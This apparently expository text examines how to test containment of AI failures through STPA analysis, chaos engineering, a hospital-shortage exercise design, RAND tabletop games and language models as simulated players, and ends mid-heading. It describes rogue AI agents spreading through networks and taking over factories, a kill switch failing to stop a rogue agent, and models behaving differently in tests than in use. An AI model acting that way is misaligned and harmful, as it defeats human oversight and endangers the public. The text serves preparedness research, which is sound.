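Researchers have begun to use STPA to study how people could lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines the parts of a control loop: the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the process itself, the means of acting on it, the sensors and the delays. For each part, the paper identifies ways AI could cause a loss of control and turns them into prompts for people who run such systems. It demonstrates the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses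 AI agents to monitor chats.

Their central point is that the AIs in a system might all operate exactly as their developers trained them and still create a hazard. An AI in the loop may also be either the controller or the thing that people are trying to control. The hospital's ordering agent is both, because it controls the stock while the pharmacist controls its orders.

The paper is a limited guide to a mixed system, however. Barrett and colleagues concentrate on a simple control structure in normal operation, and say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems without a single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. The hospital network has all three, and even one hospital has the last, since its agent and pharmacist decide on each order together. The paper also assumes that the AI system already exists, so it does not help in deciding whether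 to deploy one at all.

### Breaking things on purpose

A map contains only the failures somebody thought of. Software engineers therefore also use fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately and watching what happens. Doing this to running services is called chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are present to respond. Google's disaster-recovery tests cover people as well as machines, for example by treating key staff as unreachable.

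A careful test has a simple order. Suppose engineers want to know whether the hospitals' ordering software can survive the loss of a server.

1. They describe the normal condition in numbers. For example, the software confirms 99% of orders within a minute.
2. They write down a prediction, such as that the figure will stay at 99% if one of the two servers stops.
3. They stop the server.
4. They limit the fault's reach by sending only one order in twenty through the affected system, and they compare those orders with the rest.
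5. They restore the server at once if confirmations fall below a figure they chose beforehand, such as 95%.

The written prediction matters because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. If confirmations fall to 96%, engineers who made no prediction might be pleased that the service survived, while those who predicted 99% would look for the cause.

Limiting a fault's reach makes it harder to study containment. If engineers let only one hospital's orders pass through the faulty system, they cannot find out whether the fault would have spread to other hospitals. Small faults in a live system are a good way to test a single barrier, but testing how far a failure spreads requires a copy of the whole network, where organisers can let it spread.

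Jackson and McKay similarly compare exercises to engineering tests. Causing a failure directly is a good way to study its consequences, though not its probability. Planners can also overload the system until something breaks, much as engineers run a component at high temperature so that it fails sooner. This can expose weaknesses that nobody had listed. But if the invented emergency far exceeds what the responders planned for, the overload itself may have caused the failures, so planners should be careful about expecting them in smaller emergencies.

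Much of the chaos engineer's routine works for people and institutions too. A hospital can measure its normal performance, write down predictions and agree on a signal for stopping. The biggest difference is that nobody can reset people. Engineers can restore a server and repeat the same fault 500 times, but a pharmacist who has approved 810 unnecessary vials in an exercise will probably double-check stock figures for weeks.

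Institutions also change between runs. If the supplier's rationing rule performs badly, the supplier may rewrite it before the next run. That is good for patients, but the second run tests a different system, so the organisers can't combine the two results as repeated measurements. Staff who feel that an exercise tricked them may also become less willing to admit mistakes, which would weaken the response to a real crisis.

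Organisers can reduce these effects by using a fresh shift of pharmacists for each run, including days without any fault, and randomly assigning versions to teams. The six hospitals have many pharmacists, but there is only one supplier and one health authority. Because the decisions of these two connect all six hospitals, they have the most influence on how far a failure spreads, but they are also the hardest participants to replace between runs.

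### A design for the hospital exercise

One exercise for the six hospitals can combine these methods. The numbers below are invented, and a real region would have to choose its own.

1. The organisations agree on the limit before anyone writes the scenario. Here they keep the earlier one: after a single misread stock figure, no more than one hospital runs out, for no more than 48 hours.

2. The organisers draw the map. It shows the tasks involved in ordering, rationing and releasing the reserve, and what each person and agent can see. They mark three barriers: the pharmacist's check, the supplier's rationing rule and the authority's reserve.

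3. They decide what will be real. This is an exercise with live agents, so the agents, the pharmacists and the official on duty act as themselves on a sealed copy of the ordering system. A computer model keeps track of the imaginary vials, deliveries and patients. Other staff cover the pharmacists' normal work so that no real patient has to wait.

4. They check that the system can exceed the limit. To do this, they run the software without the people, remove every barrier and let the error spread. If each hospital starts with thirty days' supply, nobody will run out during a ten-day run, and the exercise will look like a success whatever the participants do. The organisers should use the stock levels that hospitals really hold in a bad week. If the unchecked error still stays within the limit, the stock on the shelves is enough to contain it, and they can save the cost of the full exercise.

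5. They spend two days recording normal operation and then write down their predictions. They might expect a pharmacist to stop the bad order within an hour and every other hospital to keep at least one day's supply.

6. On the third day, they change the first hospital's stock figure from 900 to 90. Nobody announces this, and the controllers give no hints. If a pharmacist catches the order at once, the run has tested only the first barrier. In the next run, the organisers therefore let the order through themselves, to see whether the supplier or the authority can contain the result.

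7. Later runs add the failures from the reliability curve. Slow coordination, manual ordering and missing legal authority can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Software can play all eight many times, with simple rules in place of the people. The organisers then choose the two or three most worrying combinations for runs with real staff.

8. Throughout each run, they record every hospital's stock each hour, how long any hospital is without the antibiotic, and how many imaginary patients go untreated. They also record when somebody first notices the error, when another organisation hears about it, and when someone with the power to act does so. In some sessions they test the pharmacists with known bad orders, under light and heavy workloads, and remove these orders after each decision so that they do not affect the imaginary stock.

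9. They set two stopping rules. If an order or message reaches a real system, or the exercise interferes with the care of a real patient, anyone taking part can halt the run immediately. Otherwise the run continues until all six hospitals have had normal stock for two days, or until ten days after the fault. It does not end when a second hospital runs out. The claim has failed by then, but the organisers still need to learn whether the shortage stops at two hospitals or reaches all six.

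The exercise has to run in real time, at least while people are making decisions. If the organisers squeezed ten days into an afternoon, the official would have minutes to make a choice that might normally take a day. Running in real time is expensive, and a sponsor who cannot afford it would do better to test a smaller claim, such as whether pharmacists catch the error on the first day, than to speed up the clock and claim to have tested the 48-hour limit.

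## Exercises in which officials face an AI crisis

Exercises about AI emergencies are usually much smaller than the ten-day hospital design. A dozen or so people spend two hours in a room discussing what they would do in an invented disaster. RAND, whose researchers developed response reliability analysis, counts hundreds of such simulations in its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though researchers disagree about the definition.

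### How a "Day After" exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adapts an older RAND format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

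The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The group then discusses its objectives, considers options that its imaginary staff have prepared, and recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with later news, usually worse, and the group discusses the crisis again. At the end, the players look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also ask what could have prevented the crisis.

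A note-taker records the central issues in the discussion, the capabilities the players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that they thought someone should write. The notes cover both what players ask for directly and what their discussion implies they would need. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs. Some of the needs in the final report are therefore the analysts' interpretation of the discussion, and players may not have stated them in that form.

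### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND played this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

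The four groups were very different.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the last group. Some were very senior, including former deputy secretaries. The third group had one government staff member and nine junior analysts, so its view of what the National Security Council would do came almost entirely from people who had never held a senior job there.

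The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for gathering ideas, but if the fourth group reached a different conclusion from the first, nobody could tell whether the cause was the players, the revisions or chance.

### Who did it

All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer changed what they should do. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully, partly to discourage China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread.

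The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. A wrong guess could therefore waste time and might also rule out the one measure that would contain the failure.

The players looked for "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For the hospitals, counting the vials on the shelf is a similar option, because it helps whether the shortage comes from a stopped factory, hoarding or a misread figure.

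"No-regret" measures may be the most useful idea from the four runs for containment, because a measure that works against every suspect can start before the investigation ends. The name is slightly too generous, though, since isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean still cuts off its customers.

The exercise could not show how long attribution takes, because the organisers told the players the answer at the start of the second turn. In a real attack, attribution might take months.

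### Shutting down some systems and leaving others on

Every group wanted to switch off only the machines that the agents might have infected, and every group doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most at risk. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which was too general for them to work out what to unplug.

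For a selective shutdown, the government would need to know which systems are in use and where, and to reach the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad, at short notice. The off switch would also have to work on a machine that an attacker already controls, so some players wanted switches built into the hardware. Two of the groups that worked backwards from the crisis also worried about security and civil rights. Their concerns seem reasonable, since a switch that can stop every delivery robot in a country would attract attackers and give the government considerable power.

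The players also asked for estimates of the economic and social effects of their own emergency measures. These effects matter for containment because a shutdown can shift harm to other people, as when driverless cars trapped ambulances in the imagined cascade of 2028.

### The missing plan

The players thought that any response would need a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and that the United States had neither written one nor built the means to carry it out. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up by both sides before the crisis. They had no good way to attack the agents themselves. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

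Two groups discussed what the public should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks. If the agents had done so, a single cause would have disabled both the infrastructure and the coordination needed to restore it.

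This was easy to miss in a discussion because nobody had to place a call. In an operations-based exercise, a controller could have cut the phone lines, and every group would have found the problem within minutes.

### What the players' answers can tell us

In all four runs the AI existed only in the briefings. The organisers wrote both turns beforehand, so nothing the players recommended could contain the failure or make it worse. The agents spread around the world between the turns, and a group that isolated every suspicious data centre would have heard the same news a week later as a group that did nothing.

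The results are the players' judgements about what a government would need. Nobody operated a barrier. No company received an order to stop its vehicles, and no engineer tried to disconnect a water plant.

The reliability of those judgements depends on who made them. A former deputy secretary's statement that no shutdown plan exists is stronger evidence than a junior analyst's informed guess, because the former deputy secretary helped to run the government, but the findings combine the two. Someone could also check such a claim without another exercise by asking the agencies whether they have a plan.

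The method is probably also biased towards finding gaps, because note-takers look for capabilities and plans that the players want. A group that thought the existing ones were adequate would give the note-takers less to write down.

Smith and colleagues argue that because AGI does not exist yet, nobody knows which factors will matter most in a crisis or how those factors affect one another. They present the game as a way to explore these questions with people who have different kinds of experience, and do not claim to have tested a response. They also expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly in reaction to particular incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. That would make it useful to think through some of the incidents now. They kept the exercise to two hours and asked for no preparation so that many different people could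 play.

This is a good argument for the first few runs. The conflict between confronting China and asking for its help came up in discussion, and an engineer modeling the same attack on a computer could easily have left diplomacy out. The argument weakens as more groups name the same gaps, because the main problem is then familiar and the harder question is whether a proposed remedy works.

Rich Girven, a co-author of later reports in the series, relates the games to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of control and communication, in which feedback is central. But when the second turn ignores the first, players get no feedback from the events they are trying to control.

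As a step in this direction, Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players could identify the attacker quickly or face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could show whether such a capability changes players' decisions. To learn whether it also reduces the damage, someone would have to adjudicate how far the agents spread after each decision.

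### The later games

RAND has since used the same format for different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games with former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games whose players also came from business and civil society.

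| Scenario | Games | The crisis | Some of what players or authors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure | Fast attribution, selective shutdown, a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Disease surveillance and early warning |
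| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits anger about AI in the United States, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Fast attribution, clearer roles for federal and state governments |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | AI disrupts the economy and displaces workers | Live data on the labour market, emergency spending powers approved in advance |

In the Viral Uplift games, players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority, better surveillance for new diseases, did not depend on settling either dispute. Early warning helps regardless of who made a virus or whether anyone did, so it comes close to a no-regret option.

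The Societal Warfare players again struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond usefully, because they could not easily tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart. They also noticed that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without a clear way to reach federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved.

Another result from these games deserves less weight. According to RAND, players concluded that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The players may well be right, but this is their opinion rather than evidence of propaganda's effects, because the scenario assumed that the messages succeeded and no members of the public took part.

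The series includes more games than the table suggests. RAND has also published observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. These games use five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and European Energy, about a period in which technical control, economic stability and public trust might collapse. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios. The two collections have similar dates and share at least one scenario, so adding their totals could count some games twice.

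### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* had more consistent groups. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises together. In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

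In the crisis, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, but no AI goes rogue. The government has publicly supported and funded the company that makes FlowGPT. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

The second turn cleverly removes a company's control over access as a barrier. While FlowGPT is the only problem, ministers can press one company to restrict access to its model, but no company can withdraw every copy of the open model once people have downloaded it. Some of the protection then has to come from the systems under attack, which explains why the officials also discussed how to strengthen critical infrastructure.

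In the first turn the government has a conflict of interest. To act against FlowGPT, ministers have to admit they backed a product they failed to supervise, and they may damage a company they regard as a national asset. They also cannot independently judge how dangerous the model is, so they rely on assessments the company chooses to provide. The hospitals would be in a similar position if the health authority had paid for the ordering agents and only their manufacturer could say whether they were faulty.

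The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, because they were unsure when a rising number of attacks stops being a routine problem for specialists and becomes a national emergency. They therefore wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. The two observers of the hospital shortage disagreed for the same reason, but in this exercise the argument also took time that the ministers could have spent responding.

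### Findings that recur

Several of these exercises drew the complaint that players found out too slowly what was happening, which they needed to know before they could choose a response. In the Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare games, the players could not identify the attacker, and the European officials could not agree on how serious the attacks were.

Governments also depend on companies for information. Robot Insurgency players observed that most AI expertise is in private firms and that the owners of affected networks hold much of the information. The European officials wanted their own capacity to evaluate models, and RAND also recommended this after the economic games.

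Players also repeatedly needed international cooperation that they could not arrange in time. Robot Insurgency players wanted channels in place before the crisis began, and the European officials found negotiations too slow once their crisis had started.

The agreement would be more convincing if unrelated teams had reached it with different methods. RAND helped design all of these exercises, the format hardly changes, and the scripts produce some of the results. For example, officials who must act against a company their government has funded will naturally discuss the downsides of doing so.

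Findings that the script did not supply are more informative. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise did not know which American infrastructure they should disconnect first. Nothing in the scenario required this, and the real committee might not know either.

### Other exercises and company planning

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise in June 2024 in which more than fifty specialists from government and industry spent four hours discussing a security incident in an AI system. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook on how companies and government can share information about such incidents. The playbook is a modest result, but later exercises can test the procedure it sets out.

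In Intelligence Rising, a game set in the years before a crisis, players explore how AI might develop, and their choices about competition and cooperation shape the story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It describes races to build AI as destabilising, stresses international cooperation as a way to reduce catastrophic risks, and notes how hard it is to align the interests of companies with those of nations. Forty-three games are enough for facilitators to notice habits among players, but they are weaker evidence about real governments, whose members have careers and voters to think about. The games also provide more evidence about how a dangerous situation might arise than about whether anyone could contain it.

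AI companies hold exercises of their own. In October 2026, Axios reported that senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster (republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

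Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called the warning "far-fetched."

The planning that Axios describes is mostly political. The companies expect the public and Congress to turn against them, and they want to educate members of Congress now to influence the laws that follow. This planning deals with what happens after containment has failed, so it could help the companies survive a disaster without making the disaster any smaller.

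One proposal they expect to face is a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which has some support in both parties and in the industry. Experts have questioned whether switching off every AI system is feasible, much as the Robot Insurgency players doubted that the government could shut down machines selectively. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. A discussion can reveal support for such a switch but not whether it works, which has to be tested by using it.

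### Plans for a loss of control

Researchers have begun to outline the response plans that players keep asking for. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. They divide the response into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in all three.

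Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. No clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls remain essential for containment but may not be enough, especially if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

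These gaps affect one another. A containment measure that works on the first day may fail in the second week, so late detection or a long argument about whether to declare an emergency can cause an otherwise sound measure to fail. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting of AI risks and potential incidents, and to protect employees who raise concerns.

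*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a scale of severity that could help with escalation. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic damage US agencies use to identify a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

On this scale, an event can count as "bounded" even after enormous harm, provided that people can still contain it. In the hospital exercise, by contrast, the word implies a limit set beforehand. The scale is hard to apply while a crisis is under way. The agents in Robot Insurgency could belong in either of the top two categories, depending on whether anyone eventually stops them, and the scenario ends before the players find out.

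An escalation threshold has to be based on facts people can observe at the time. For example, the hospitals could agree that when any two of them have less than one day's supply, the official on duty at the health authority must decide within two hours whether to release the reserve. Those numbers might be wrong, but a drill could show whether the official learns of the shortage and decides in time.

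## Language models playing people and institutions

Such a drill takes an hour or two of a senior official's time, and the ten-day hospital exercise takes far more. Even RAND filled most of the seats in its Robot Insurgency runs with analysts. People who have played a scenario also know how it ends, so they can't play it again as if it were new.

Many designers therefore use language models to play some or all of the roles. A model can start each run with no memory of the last, so designers can simulate the same crisis hundreds of times, change one detail at a time and see a range of outcomes, while a game with people gives them only one.

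### One turn of Snow Globe

In Snow Globe, the system by Hogan and Brennen, the hospital shortage would go through a loop like this.

1. The designer writes a role description for each player. The health authority's might read: "You are the official on duty. Protect patients, but keep enough in reserve for an epidemic."
2. An inject starts the turn. The first hospital reports that it has two days' stock left.
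3. The software puts a standard question to each player's model: "What action or actions do you take in response?"
4. The moderator's model turns the players' plans into a story of the next week. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to its prompt is enough to produce events that no player ordered, such as unrest.
5. The software adds the story to the written history, and the next turn starts from there. Designers can give each player a separate history, so that the hospitals don't read what only the supplier knows.

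Nothing in this basic loop counts the vials. Hogan and Brennen also report that the moderator sometimes invents plans the players never made. This could invalidate the result of a containment test. For example, the moderator could end the shortage by writing that the authority opened its reserve, even though no player decided to open it.

To check that role descriptions matter, researchers had models lead two fictional countries that both claim one province. A "dove" was told to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" was told to pursue its country's aims even if that meant war. In 20 runs of each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, four times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher. Since the hawks' instructions mentioned war as an option, the result mainly shows that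 the models followed instructions.

Human players answer the same prompts on a web page, and one person can lead a team of models that offer advice. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, describe a game of this kind that the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel held in April 2025. Six people responded to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant whose temperament they had picked from a list. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered, though presumably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. *AgentBnB* (2025) similarly puts people and model teammates in one tabletop exercise for cybersecurity training.

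Brennan and colleagues found that a small model often drifted towards negotiation even when its role called for something else, and that a larger model did this less. If a model playing a hospital that hoards supplies drifted the same way, it would share its stock, and the shortage would look easier to contain than it is.

### A wargame against a simulated Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve countries played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to work out whether it is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

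The game had five turns. In each turn, the model received a prompt that assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest weight on Putin's regime, and set a points penalty for escalation. The penalty was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. A gamemaster checked the model's output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's realism afterwards. No human team played Russia for comparison, so these judgments are the only evidence of how realistic the model was.

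They recognised much of the model's behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports, released staged video of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. The NATO players then split over whether to press on or show restraint.

The specialists' main complaint was that the simulated Russia was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. Wolfe blames both the models' training text and the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution. The designers had therefore built in some of the model's restraint. The model also made factual mistakes. In one turn, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

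A more important criticism for containment is that the model simulated what Wolfe calls a "frictionless state apparatus". Every turn, it produced neatly coordinated actions, with none of the supply problems, corruption or distorted reports that slow the real Russian state.

Under the rules, only NATO could be held up by internal disagreement. Its players had thirty minutes to reach a majority consensus, and if they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn. The prompt for Russia required one unified decision every time. Wolfe also describes the whole game as covering about a day in one place and each turn as covering about a day in another, so a reader can't tell whether Russia had five hours or twenty-four to organise each package.

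### Comparisons with human players

To learn whether a language model behaves like the people it stands in for, researchers have to give both the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first advised on rules for using a new AI weapon and then, after it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, on what to do next. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

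The researchers compared how often teams of human experts and simulated teams chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts by this measure.

Some differences between the models and the experts persisted however the researchers varied the set-up. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. This seems to contradict Hogan and Brennen's results with doves and hawks, but they gave each model a goal, while in this study one model simulated a whole team from descriptions of its members.

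Those models are now outdated. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six that were current early this year, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students in four crisis games. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time. The second-round figures are hardly better. The set-up may be partly responsible, because the students chose again after discussing the first round's results, while the prompt printed in the paper calls for a model's choices in both rounds, for every country, in one answer. Only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

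Agreement was highest in a wildfire game with roles for FEMA, the Red Cross and a power utility. This is mildly encouraging for the hospital case, but the game had only one round, and a shortage spreads over several.

The models in these games explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, but models behave very differently in other games. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing nuclear powers. On an escalation scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models in Payne's games sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never conceded anything or withdrew. Because a model's behavior can vary this much between games, a designer can't measure its bias in one game and subtract it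 in the next.

An article on War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, objects that Payne's results are weak evidence of how people would act in a nuclear crisis and better evidence of how models act in games. The objection is fair, because no people played. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' moves in a game about Greenland with the behaviour of real governments in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015.

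### Plausible, average or as varied as people

The standards for stand-ins differ across these studies. In the Arctic game, their moves only had to be plausible. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether models choose each action as often as people do, on average. A stricter standard would require a stand-in's choices to vary as much as people's do, including rare mistakes.

Language models standing in for people do worst at reproducing the variety in human answers. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models against an unpublished 2010 survey about buying instant noodles. The subject is far from a crisis, but the test is unusually clean because the models are unlikely to have seen the survey in training. Several models predicted quite well which brand people would choose under each of twelve promotions. For the number of packets, even the best model's predictions were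 more than twice as far from the human distribution as a forecast that ignored the promotion and repeated the overall spread of human answers. Prompting the models to reason first made the match worse.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training rewards them for predicting common text. They reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which had a human or published benchmark. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread. Most of those nine found less variety than among people.

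Running a model more times does not solve this. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a language study, reports that a model gave the maximum rating in every trial of one kind, even at a randomness setting that researchers often assume will imitate human variety. The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work in which rerunning the same crisis prompt changed the decision, but variation between runs of one model is noise around that model's own tendencies and need not resemble the differences between people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that varying the role descriptions doesn't reliably help either. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) tests further training on a small set of human answers as a remedy.

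Suppose deliveries to the hospitals fall short and each of the six pharmacists decides how much extra to order. Each has a 90% chance of ordering nothing extra and a 10% chance of panicking and ordering 500 extra vials, so the average is 50. A stand-in that always orders 50 extra vials matches that average but misses the spread, because it never places a 500-vial order.

If the supplier can absorb 400 extra vials a day before it starts rationing, the six stand-ins never trigger rationing, because they order only 300 between them. Six people trigger it in about 47% of runs, because one person panicking is enough and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶. If the supplier can absorb only 250, the simulation overestimates the risk, because the stand-ins trigger rationing in every run and people still do so in about 47%.

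So to show that failures stay contained, organisers need stand-ins that meet the strictest standard, at least in roles where one unusual choice can spread the failure. A much lower standard is enough for finding weaknesses. If a run with merely plausible stand-ins ends with all six hospitals empty, the organisers have found a route to failure worth testing, however unlikely it is. But even a thousand runs that end well are weak evidence of containment if the stand-ins never panic.

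Designers can also supply the variety themselves. If drills show that pharmacists approve one bad order in ten, the software can give each simulated pharmacist a 10% chance of approving a bad order and have the model write only the messages. This method needs decisions that people make often enough for designers to estimate a rate, so it is hard to apply to rare ones, such as an official opening the reserve once in five years.

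### Whether one model can be a health authority

Simulating the official is only part of the difficulty, because the health authority is an institution. Its actions depend on its legal powers, who is on shift, how long a message takes to reach the right desk and whether the departments agree. None of these is a matter of one person's judgement, which is roughly what a model is told to imitate in a role description.

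Language models have so far simulated disagreement poorly. Lamparth and colleagues describe "farcical harmony" in the discussions their models wrote. The simulated experts made short statements and rarely contradicted one another, even when the prompt told them to debate. A Snow Globe team always reaches a decision because its leader writes one for it, whereas real committees sometimes adjourn without deciding.

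Every turn, the software prompts each player with the standard question of what it does, and each player answers. The simulation can therefore miss what may be the most common failure in a real shortage, that nobody consults the authority until after the weekend.

Suppose the second hospital will run out 36 hours after the first report of a shortage, while the first hospital is still empty. The organisers' limit allows only one hospital to run out. A language model playing the authority reads the report and releases the reserve at once. The last column gives invented times for an authority slowed by a weekend rota and legal review.

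| Step | Stand-in | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| The duty official reaches the director | 0 hours | 6 hours |
| Lawyers check that the power covers a shortage without an epidemic | 0 hours | 10 hours |
| Another region objects, and the director settles it | 0 hours | 12 hours |
| Lorries deliver the vials | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 12 hours | 40 hours |

The vials arrive a day early and the failure stays bounded when a model stands in for the authority, but with the real authority they arrive four hours late and a second hospital runs out. Every decision in both columns is sensible, and the model may even have made the same choice the director eventually makes, so an expert who read the transcript would find nothing wrong with it.

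### Writing the delays into the rules

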